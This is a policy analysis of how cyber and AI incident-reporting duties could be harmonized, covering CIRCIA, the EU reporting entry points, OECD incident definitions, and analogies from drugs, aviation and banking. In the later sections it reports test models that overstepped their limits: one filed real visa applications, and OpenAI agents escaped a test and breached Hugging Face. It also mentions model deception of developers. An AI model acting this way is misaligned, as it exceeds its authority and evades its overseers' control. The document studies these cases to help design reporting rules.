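The US Congress chose to accept reports made to other agencies when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Once the Act's rules take effect, companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that, for now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

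Many of the companies already report to another federal regulator. CIRCIA therefore contains an exception with three conditions:

- the company must report "substantially similar information" to another federal agency
- it must do so in a "substantially similar time frame"
- CISA and that agency must have an agreement to share the reports

Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) points out that the meaning of the two quoted phrases will matter a great deal to companies under several federal rules. Some obvious candidates for equivalence fail on timing alone, because their deadlines don't look similar to 72 hours. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives a listed company four business days after it decides that an incident is material, and the health privacy law HIPAA allows up to 60 days for a large data breach.

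The agreement exists because CISA itself needs the reports. In an agency announcement covered by Mascellino's outlet, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency uses them to spot new hacking campaigns and warn likely targets. If a hospital reports an attack only to the health department, which doesn't share the report, CISA can't warn a water company that the same group may attack it next. The agreement requires the agency that receives the report to pass it on. California's clause has no such safeguard, while New York gets the same result by requiring the developer to send a copy.

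The drawback of this safeguard is that a company can't qualify for the exception on its own. Even if two forms were identical, the company would have to file both until the agencies signed an agreement. Each regulator needs its own agreement with CISA, and a change to either reporting rule could mean checking again whether the two are similar enough.

### The 2023 count and what followed

Congress knew that federal reporting duties overlapped, so CIRCIA also set up a council of federal agencies to coordinate them. The council compiled an inventory of federal duties to report cyber incidents and compared their definitions, deadlines and required contents. It counted 45 duties in force across 22 agencies and seven more that had been proposed. The Department of Homeland Security published the results in September 2023 as *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*.

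The total shows how fragmented the federal rules were, but not how many reports one company owes, because many of the 52 apply to only one industry. A bank, for example, does not have to report under the rules for pipelines. Counting the duties that a typical bank or hospital faces after one attack would have measured the burden better.

The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a common form, and suggested studying a single web portal. It couldn't order other regulators to adopt any of these. CISA published its proposed CIRCIA rule the following April. According to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026), the proposal identified no existing requirement that would satisfy the exception.

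*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists among companies' main complaints that the proposal takes no substantial steps toward harmonization and that its definition is so broad that minor incidents would flood CISA. In June 2026, speakers from health care, car manufacturing and other sectors warned of overlapping reports at an online meeting of about 250 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). CISA promised to coordinate with other regulators but, Covington observes, did not promise to revisit the "substantially similar" standard.

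CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, moved the date to May 2026, and then aimed for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final rule may therefore recognise reports made under other laws more readily than the proposal would.

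Four years after Congress wrote the exception, nobody has used it, because the duty it would relieve hasn't begun. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a panel at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, heard in 2026 that one cyber incident at a utility can still require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions.

### The EU's single entry point

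A shared filing channel avoids the question of equivalence. Each law keeps its own duty, and the company uses one website to meet them.

The EU already runs a channel like this for one law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required manufacturers of software and connected products to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, a manufacturer files on one platform, which passes the report to the manufacturer's national cyber response team, to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale, and to ENISA. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later. The same deadlines work for every recipient because they all operate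 under the same law.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU portal for incident reports under five laws: NIS2, DORA, the CER Directive, the GDPR and eIDAS, which covers electronic identification. The proposal is in the data and cybersecurity part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the AI part, which became law in July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the principle as "report once, share many".

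According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the proposal is expected to save up to 80% of reporting. Replacing five filings with one would cut the number of filings by exactly 80%, but few incidents fall under all five laws, and filing is a small part of the work. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2 would keep its existing triggers, required contents and deadlines. A company would still have to decide which laws applied and return to the portal for each deadline.

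France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in a joint paper that a portal doesn't remove differences between the reporting rules, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)*. They preferred an information website and work to bring the rules closer together. Several governments also worried about national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, since one portal would hold details of weaknesses at banks, hospitals and power companies across the EU.

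CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, made the security case in more detail, arguing that an EU portal would attract attackers and that one configuration error could stop reporting everywhere. It added that the portal would mainly benefit companies from outside the EU, because an EU company usually reports only to the country where it is established. This last argument would be weaker for AI incidents, because Article 73 generally requires providers to report to the country where the incident occurred. A German provider with customers across Europe could therefore also have to deal with many authorities.

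The governments largely got what they wanted in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. A compromise text from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), replaced the EU portal with a national entry point in each member state. ENISA would run only an information site, which would show a company which duties applied and direct it to the right national entry point, but would be barred from accepting filings. The text would also require the Commission to report within six months on common definitions, thresholds and deadlines for the five laws. That report could eventually save companies more work than the portal would, although the Commission would still have to persuade legislators to change the laws.

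Member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and kept the national entry points, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). That position isn't law, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. CENTR thought in July that Parliament was inclined to keep the EU portal. If Parliament kept the portal in the final law and the law passed in mid-2027, the portal would open at the end of 2028 at the earliest, because Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* puts the preparation time at 18 months or more.

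AI developers would gain little in any case. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the Commission's proposal left out AI incident reports, and the May text covered the same five laws. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, asked legislators to add the AI Act and to require one template for all the laws. The Council of the EU's later negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, lists the AI Act in its title among the laws to amend, so the package could still affect the Act, though not necessarily by routing its incident reports through the entry points.

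### What each design asks of the authorities

| Design | Examples | What authorities must do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept another report | CIRCIA's exception; the state equivalence clauses | Decide whether the other law is close enough, arrange to receive the reports, and check again when either law changes | The authorities never reach a decision or agreement, or the report stays with its first recipient |
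| Narrow the duty | Article 73(9) and (10) | Decide which harms to leave to the other law and which laws qualify | An incident falls outside both duties, and nobody has to report it |
| Share a filing channel | The Cyber Resilience Act platform; the EU's proposed entry points | Build, fund and secure the channel, and send each report to the right bodies | Companies still face different definitions and deadlines, and one breach or outage can affect every law that uses the channel |

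The Council's May text would let a manufacturer's report under the Cyber Resilience Act also count under NIS2, provided it contained the relevant information. Agencies would not need to sign an agreement first, because the law itself would recognise the report. Legislators can easily write such a rule when they control both laws.

A failure like CIRCIA's wastes companies' time on duplicate reports, but the authorities still get the information. A gap under Article 73(9) is worse because no authority learns that anything is missing. Regulators have seen few AI incidents and can't predict which kinds will matter, so duplicate reports are better than missing ones.

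A shared channel that sends an early report to five authorities also sends them any mistakes in it. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that a company's first filing may become the official record against which regulators judge all its later ones. The company therefore needs to be able to correct the report in one place, and the authorities need to expect corrections.

### Could a state accept an EU report?

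CIRCIA's conditions offer a practical test of whether recognition could work between the US and the EU. Suppose the developer that loses control of a model in February 2027, with a fatal result, has signed the EU's code of practice.

The EU code allows ten days to report a death and California allows 15, so an EU report would normally reach California in time if the developer promptly learned of the model's involvement. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so they could accept an EU report only if the developer filed it well before the EU deadline.

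The EU's first report contains more information than any state requires, except that the state forms also require the reasons why the event is a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use. A developer could add both in a few lines. But a state report consisting of a date and a short description would lack most of what the AI Office needs.

Sharing reports is harder because Article 78 of the AI Act lets EU authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under confidentiality arrangements. Judging by CIRCIA, an agreement between the EU and California could take years. A quicker way, suggested by New York's copy requirement, could be for the developer to send its EU report directly to California with a cover page answering the two missing questions.

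California's legislature would have to authorize this. It should also extend the public-records exemption to the copy. Otherwise, developers would keep writing a separate, shorter report to protect their secrets. And it should accept EU reports incident by incident instead of declaring the EU's rules equivalent as a whole. The EU does not require developers to report a model that deceives them without hurting anyone, so under a general declaration California would lose reports of the one kind of incident it can now learn about before anyone is harmed.

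## Writing OECD terms into law

Authorities could accept each other's reports more easily if their laws used the same categories of events. In May 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions of "AI incident" and several related terms that could serve as those categories. The definitions are not binding, but a legislature could copy them into a statute.

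### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count an event as an AI incident if developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in one, directly or indirectly causes any of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
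- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms, so near misses count as hazards. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm, a serious breach of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. A serious AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

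Suppose software that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack last. If the dispatcher notices and sends an ambulance at once, the event is a serious hazard because the patient could have died. If the ambulance comes late and the patient suffers a minor injury, it is an incident. If the patient dies, it is a serious incident. If the software fails across a region during a heat wave and the hospitals can't cope without outside help, it is a disaster.

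The list of harms covers more than accidents. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, hate speech and misinformation as breaches of fundamental rights, and a company's financial or reputational losses as harm to property. Under this list, a chatbot that falsely says a real person has a criminal record has probably caused an AI incident, and so has a pricing tool that loses its owner money.

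### Which text came first

Work on the definitions began with informal workshops between July and October 2022. That November, OECD staff presented a preliminary definition to the organization's working party on AI, and in January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents. The group's co-chairs came from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the White House and a Slovenian research institute.

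The OECD's *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, published in October 2023, drew on more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Its levels of severity included "accident". Perset and Aranda dropped that term and added "disaster", which they adapted from United Nations and Red Cross definitions.

The OECD wanted the definitions for a common reporting framework and for the AI Incidents Monitor, a website that collects incidents from news reports. Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor of the Digital Safety Research Institute contributed what they had learned from developing the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms and near harms. None of these projects fines anyone for failing to report an incident, which helps explain why the definitions are so broad.

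The OECD followed the EU in defining serious incidents. The Commission had proposed its definition in 2021, before the workshops began. Perset and Aranda write that their definition aligns with the one in the draft AI Act, which they reprint in an annex. The European Parliament adopted that draft on March 13, 2024, and an OECD committee approved the definitions paper the next day.

The draft in the annex and the OECD's definition both cover disruption of the "management and operation" of critical infrastructure. The final AI Act has "management or operation", as the European Commission quotes it in its draft guidance, so the OECD evidently copied the wording before the EU changed it. A country that copied the OECD's text today would adopt the older version, and a company could then argue that a disruption must affect both management and operation.

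### The two definitions compared

| Element | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | OECD, serious AI incident | What the OECD adds or omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "Incident or malfunctioning" | "Event, circumstance or series of events" arising from development, use or malfunction | Adds harm from development, and harm that builds up over several events |
| Object | "An AI system" | "One or more AI systems" | Adds harm from several systems interacting |
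| Link to harm | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | The same | Nothing |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or group | Adds groups |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of "management or operation" | Serious and irreversible disruption of "management and operation" | Slightly narrower on a literal reading |
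| Rights | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights | Adds human rights in general, labor and intellectual property; omits breaches that aren't serious |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Adds communities |

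Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" so that an accumulation of small incidents could count as a serious one. For example, if a welfare agency's software underpays 40,000 people by €15 a month, no single underpayment is serious, but the series could be. The EU's definition refers to a single "incident or malfunctioning", although a regulator could treat the software's error as one malfunction with 40,000 victims.

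The OECD's "use" is also broader than the EU's wording under the Commission's draft guidance. Perset and Aranda include intentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, while the draft excludes unforeseeable misuse. If a criminal found an unforeseeable way to hurt people with a medical AI system, that would be a serious AI incident in the OECD's sense, but the system's provider might not have to report it under Article 73.

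Every harm on the EU's list also appears on the OECD's, apart from minor breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft would largely remove that difference by limiting reports to large-scale breaches, though the Commission doesn't cite the OECD as its reason.

### The common reporting framework

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal turned the definitions into a standard set of report fields. They wanted governments to agree on a format before each country built its own reporting system, because aligning the systems afterward would be expensive.

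For its paper "Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents", the OECD collected 88 possible reporting criteria from four sources: its classification of AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. Seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory.

The OECD framework determines only what a report contains, while a legal definition determines whether a company has to report an event. The framework sets no deadline or penalty, and the person reporting chooses the severity from a list that includes hazards as well as incidents. Anyone can report, including users and victims. The OECD's entry for the framework, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists it as non-binding, and Perset and colleagues intend it to complement national reporting rules.

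Suppose the emergency-call software fails in Belgium in March 2028 and the caller dies. An employee of the software's developer could fill in the main fields as follows.

| Field | Mandatory? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Dispatch software ranks heart attack last; caller dies |
| Description | Yes | The caller described chest pain as indigestion. The software gave the call the lowest priority, and an ambulance arrived after 50 minutes. |
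| How the system relates to the incident | Yes | Contributing factor |
| Submitter | Yes | Name, role and email address; works for the system's developer |
| Supporting material | Yes | Call recording and ranking log |
| Severity | Yes | Serious incident |
| Harm type | Yes | Physical |
| Date | No | March 4, 2028 |
| Country | No | Belgium |
| System name and version | No | The product's name, version 3.2 |
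| Quantification of harm | No | One death |
| Critical infrastructure | No | Public safety and emergency services |
| Link to the AI model | No | The model gives too little weight to symptoms that callers play down |
| Autonomy level | No | Low; a dispatcher approves each decision |
| Action taken | No | Mitigation: dispatchers now check every low-priority call |

The OECD framework makes the date, the country and the name of the system optional, although a regulator could hardly begin an investigation without them. Optional fields make more sense on a form open to the public, because a bereaved relative may not know which software a dispatcher used. A government that adopted the framework for companies would want to make these fields mandatory, and Perset and colleagues allow this.

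The government would also need to add fields. The framework doesn't record whether the system is high-risk or when the company learned of the event, which starts the reporting period under Article 73. It also has no field for internal use, which California and New York both require in frontier developers' reports.

If the dispatcher had noticed the error in time, most of the report would be the same. The severity would change to "serious hazard", and the entry for one death would disappear. Under Article 73, the developer would not have to report. The framework can therefore collect near misses that the AI Act's reporting duty leaves out, but only if somebody chooses to report them.

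### What the Commission's guidance takes from the OECD

The European Commission wrote in its draft guidance on Article 73 that incident monitoring under the AI Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", and it quoted the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and a serious AI incident in full. Its consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), mentions the same aim.

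The Commission uses the OECD's terms mainly to explain a gap in the AI Act, which defines "serious incident" but not "incident". This makes the Commission's draft harder to follow, because the OECD and the Act use "incident" differently. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes the harm, whereas the Act treats the incident as the cause and the harm as a separate element that makes it serious. A misclassification that hurts nobody can therefore be an "incident" under the Act, but the OECD would classify it as a hazard at most.

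A company that used OECD categories in its internal records could easily miss events it has to report. Its staff might consider only events labeled "AI incident" when deciding what to report. That would usually work under the EU definition, because a reportable event needs one of the listed harms, but a hazard can become reportable later. For example, if a misclassification filed as a hazard in January turned out in March to have led to a patient's death, staff would have to reopen the January record.

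The guidance isn't final, and its statement on alignment has no legal force. The European Commission published the draft on September 26, 2025, after missing the Act's August deadline, and accepted comments until November 7. Several passages have a bracketed ellipsis where an example or a condition should go. In its proposal for the AI Omnibus that November, the Commission listed the guidance as still in preparation. It hadn't published a final version by the time the Omnibus became law in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The delay matters less than it once would have, because the main high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027.

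Even a final version couldn't change the Act's definition, but the Commission could add the OECD's fields for severity and harm type to its reporting template for high-risk systems, which was part of the same consultation. That would be a more useful alignment than quoting the definitions in a footnote.

### Proposals outside the EU

The Commission's draft is the clearest official attempt to connect OECD terms to a binding reporting duty. American legislators have mostly used "critical safety incident" instead, in the three state laws and in the FRONTIER Act bill.

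OECD wording can still become law. The AI Act's definition of an AI *system* closely follows one the OECD adopted in 2023, and California's definition of an AI model uses much of the same language. Those definitions describe a technology, so they can be quite general without causing much harm. But a definition that determines whether a company must file a report within 72 hours has to settle many more borderline cases.

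The US government may soon need its own definition of an AI incident. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for flagging them to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026). In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer argues that governments will deal with AI harms more easily if everyone works from a shared factual record.

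The announcement followed an event that shows why the choice of terms matters. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

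Those facts seem to include none of the OECD's harms. A few officials may have wasted some time, but nobody was hurt and no service stopped. The event is better described as an AI hazard, since a model that submits real government forms during a test could plausibly cause harm next time. If Michael's process borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI incident and left out hazards, developers wouldn't have to report events like this one.

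*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's new rules by calling for independent incident reporting on open models and AI agents. It cites a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. OECD terms suit this proposal better than "critical safety incident" does, because they cover any AI system, regardless of how much computing its training used. Under the OECD terms, the worm would be a hazard until it harmed someone outside the experiment.

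### Broad terms in a binding law

A website that monitors news reports can use broad terms because an editor can delete any entry that doesn't belong. A company legally required to report incidents would have to decide whether each event fits those terms, often with a lawyer's help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, lists purpose, thresholds and enforcement among the choices that shape a reporting system. Many minor reports help a system meant to spot trends, but they could cause an emergency office with a small staff to miss urgent ones.

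Copying the OECD's definition of "AI incident" into a statute would be a mistake, because a chatbot company with a billion users would have to report every false accusation that damaged someone's reputation, and probably couldn't find them all. Supporters of OECD terms can answer that a legislature should copy "serious AI incident" instead, as the EU in effect already does. This would eliminate most of the unnecessary reports.

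Copying the OECD's terms into law would also leave the most important word, "serious", undefined. Perset and Aranda write that the seriousness of an incident depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Two countries could pass identical statutes and still receive reports of different events, because one might count a night in hospital as serious harm to health while the other might count only a permanent injury. That flexibility helped the OECD's members agree on a text, but it greatly reduces what a country gains by copying that text.

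Some of the harms the OECD lists would also have odd effects in a statute. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. If a law required developers to report serious AI incidents in the OECD's sense, a developer facing a large copyright lawsuit might have to report its own alleged infringement to a safety regulator. Few legislators would want that, and they could delete intellectual property from the list. But each country would delete different items, and the definitions would begin to diverge again.

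### Penalties and vague terms

Vague wording is a bigger problem when a mistake is expensive. Under the AI Act, a provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, according to Latham & Watkins. Companies already complain that the Act's terms are unclear, as DLA Piper notes. The OECD's wording adds more unclear terms, such as harm to "communities".

The Commission's draft shows how hard it is to make the wording precise. Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost of repair isn't decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. On a literal reading, a robot vacuum cleaner that destroys a €30 lamp has caused serious harm to property. The draft avoids that result only by adding in a footnote that the assessment should also consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, which would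 again leave companies guessing what "serious" means.

The draft's guidance on infrastructure is better because an engineer could apply its tests without a lawyer. It suggests that a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, permanently disables a rail junction that would take years to replace, or destroys patient records that nobody can reliably restore. If it isn't clear within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, the provider should send an initial report.

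The OECD's phrase "series of events" creates a separate problem with deadlines. In the welfare example, the agency might find ten underpayments in April, 2,000 in May and the rest in June. A company can't know in April that the total will become serious, so a deadline counted from the first error would pass before the duty to report arose. A statute could solve this by starting the reporting period, as New York does, when the developer reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred.

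Legislatures can still use OECD terms. EU law already uses nearly the same words in rules backed by large fines, and courts regularly interpret words like "serious". A legislature could also fine companies only for failing to report the clearest cases, such as deaths, and require reports of other incidents without penalizing companies that fail to file them. Or it could replace "serious" with numerical thresholds, as California did for catastrophic risk. Thresholds give companies more certainty, but the statute would then keep the OECD's term without its definition.

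### Dangerous behavior that harms nobody

Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if nobody is harmed. In OECD terms, that event is a serious AI hazard at most. If California replaced its own list of reportable events with the OECD term "serious AI incident", developers would no longer have to report deception that harmed nobody.

The OECD's terms would do better than California's in other cases. In July 2026, during an in-house test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, as Herbosch describes. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents had carried it out, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). California officials said the event fell below the state's mandatory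 reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

That breach would almost certainly be an AI incident under the OECD's definition. The models were still being tested, but the definition covers harm from development. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion into its systems, and the OECD counts a company's financial losses as harm to property. Whether the harm was serious is more debatable. If Hugging Face had blocked the agents before they got in, the same escape would have been only a hazard, even though it would have revealed just as much about OpenAI's safeguards.

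A statute could also require reports of hazards, but the test "could plausibly lead" is even vaguer than "serious". Almost any error in a widely used model could plausibly hurt someone. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. A duty to report every plausible hazard would leave them much of that choice, because an engineer who wanted to avoid a report could usually argue that harm was implausible.

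A better answer is to combine the OECD's category with a list. A statute could require reports of serious AI incidents and of a few named serious AI hazards, such as a model deceiving its developer or escaping from a test environment. New York's repealed 2025 text had a similar structure. This approach fits the OECD's intentions, since Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

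A legislature that wanted to hear about stolen model weights within days would need to give the theft its own entry on the list. Hackers who copy the weights aren't developing or using an AI system, and nothing has malfunctioned, so the theft is a hazard only if their likely use of the model counts as part of the event.

### Using the terms on reporting forms

Governments could get some of the benefit by adding the OECD's severity and harm-type fields to their reporting forms, without changing any legal definition. Each authority would keep its own test for when a company must report. A developer reporting the emergency-call death would select "serious incident" and "physical", which would take under a minute. New York's new office might be able to add the fields under its rulemaking power, and the Commission could add them to the high-risk template before finalizing it.

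Officials in different countries could then compare reports by type of harm, even where their laws required different reports. Comparisons by severity would be less reliable as long as each jurisdiction defines "serious" for itself. The form could reduce that problem by also requiring the OECD's field for deaths, injuries and financial losses, so that officials could compare the numbers directly.

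## Whether shared definitions are achievable

If governments added the OECD's fields to their forms, they would agree on what a report contains but not on which events companies must report. They could agree on more, or on less. The table lists four degrees of agreement, starting with the most demanding.

| Degree of agreement | What the jurisdictions share | What each one keeps | Nearest example in AI |
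|---|---|---|---|
| One legal definition | The words that decide which events a company must report | Deadlines, penalties and recipients | California and New York |
| Common core with local additions | A minimum list of reportable events | The freedom to require reports of other events | None yet |
| Common report form | The fields of the report | Its own test for what a company must report | The OECD's 29 fields, which no law requires |
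| Crosswalk, a table that matches one law's terms with another's | Nothing | Everything | The Future of Privacy Forum's chart of the California and New York acts |

California and New York now share a legal definition of an AI incident. Governor Hochul signed the amendment adopting California's definition less than six months after California enacted SB 53, so a shared definition can come quickly when one legislature is willing to copy another. New York gave up its own wider definition to do this. The two states' reporting deadlines still differ.

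Shared definitions are relatively easy to reach between two American states with similar aims. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and banks have tried to agree across continents, and each group settled for a different degree of agreement.

### Serious adverse events in drug trials

A company testing a new drug often runs trials in several countries at once, and it may have to report one patient's death to the regulators in all of them. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which included the drug regulators of the EU, Japan and the United States, endorsed common terms for these reports on October 27, 1994. Under its guideline, E2A, which the US drug regulator published as FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), an adverse event is serious if it does any of the following:

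- causes death
- threatens the patient's life
- puts the patient in the hospital or prolongs a hospital stay
- causes persistent or significant disability
- involves a birth defect

Doctors should usually also treat an event as serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes.

Hospital records can settle most of these points. The OECD left each country to decide what "serious" means, but under E2A an inpatient stay always counts. E2A also distinguishes "serious" from "severe", because a severe headache may not be medically important. It classes an event as life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death when it happened, not if it might have been fatal had it been worse. AI legislators who want reports of near misses could borrow that test, which is much narrower than the OECD's "could plausibly lead".

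E2A also gives a company seven days to notify regulators of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction in a trial, and eight more to send as complete a report as possible. It allows 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions. These deadlines apply only if the company reasonably suspects that the drug caused the reaction. A reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity doesn't match the existing product information. This keeps urgent reports focused on new dangers, although a worrying rise in a known reaction may also need a quick report. California's definition of catastrophic risk is almost the opposite, because it covers only foreseeable risks.

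The regulators didn't have to agree on everything. They found no standard international vocabulary for how likely a drug is to have caused a reaction, so they settled for a "reasonable causal relationship". They also had earlier work to build on. The World Health Organization had published a definition of an adverse drug reaction in 1972, 22 years before E2A, and more than 30 centers that worked with the organization had since agreed on the basic terms. The ICH's experts reviewed the existing definitions and wrote one meant to "encompass the spirit and meaning of them all".

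The FDA's binding regulations still used other definitions and time frames when it published E2A in March 1995, and in a footnote the agency told companies to follow the regulations until it revised them. Australia's regulator, the TGA, adopted the guideline in principle, particularly its definitions and time frames, but left out some elements and explained others in terms of local requirements.

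E2A also left a gap, because it covered drugs still in development. Many companies and regulators applied its concepts to drugs already on sale, but the ICH concluded that those drugs needed further guidance. It issued a separate guideline, E2D, in November 2003, according to the revision history in ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2024). The revised text, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), appeared 22 years later. AI regulators may face a similar split between models a company uses only internally and models it has released.

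### Accidents and serious incidents in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to its 1944 founding convention. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an event in the operation of an aircraft is an accident if someone is killed or seriously injured, or if the aircraft goes missing or suffers damage or structural failure that requires repair. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident", according to the text reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka.

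In aviation, a serious incident is a near miss, whereas under the EU's AI Act it requires actual harm. If an AI system that helps air traffic controllers directs two airliners onto the same runway and one pulls up in time, the event would be a serious incident to an accident investigator but not to an AI regulator, unless it also caused one of the harms listed in the Act. Because two laws can use the same term for different events, even a shared vocabulary needs a crosswalk that maps one law's definitions to the other's.

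Countries may depart from Annex 13, but they have to tell ICAO how their rules differ. A cover sheet in ICAO's *Annex 13. Edition 2* shows that ICAO was publishing these differences for the annex's first edition by June 1952. Countries still notify differences from the thirteenth edition, which came out in July 2024 according to IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations.

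Australia's 11-page list of differences, dated November 2024, includes its definition of a serious injury (Airservices Australia, 2024). Australia counts an injury as serious if it would usually require admission to the hospital within seven days. This is less specific than the annex's definition and covers more injuries, but the list puts it in the category for rules that are less protective or only partly implemented. If AI authorities exchanged lists of differences, they should therefore describe each difference in words, because a category label alone can mislead readers.

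Australia's reporting law also uses its own term, "transport safety matters", but its accident investigators apply Annex 13's definitions when they classify reports in their database. AI authorities could do the same. California's emergency office could keep collecting reports of "critical safety incidents" and the AI Office reports of "serious incidents", and officials at both could sort them into shared categories. Companies wouldn't have to learn another definition, and no legislature would have to change its law. But the authorities could sort only the reports they received, so California would still have no record of a theft that it doesn't require anyone to report.

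FAA's *GEN 1.7* lists no US differences from Annex 13's definitions. The differences it does list concern what happens after an event. American investigators can't look into every serious incident, and American law makes public much of the evidence that the annex would protect. Even so, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) gives airlines a list of serious incidents they must report immediately, such as a failure of the flight controls or a crew member becoming too ill to work. Airlines can apply this list in minutes, without having to judge what counts as a "high probability of an accident".

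Aviation also has a standard report format. After an investigation, the country in charge sends ICAO a data report with the type of event, date, place, aircraft model and phase of flight. ICAO can therefore compare events from countries whose reporting laws differ.

### A common form for banks

An international bank may have to report a single software failure to regulators in several countries. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a common format for such reports, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*. It has 87 fields, 39 of them optional.

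The Financial Stability Board started with the form because it had found in 2023 a "high degree of commonality" in what authorities required banks to report about cyber incidents. Regulators and companies then developed FIRE together over 18 months. They estimated that more than 80% of the fields would need little or moderate design effort, and held several rounds of workshops on the rest. They also tested the format on different kinds of incident. It covers who is reporting and to whom, what happened, how much damage it did, and what caused it, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026).

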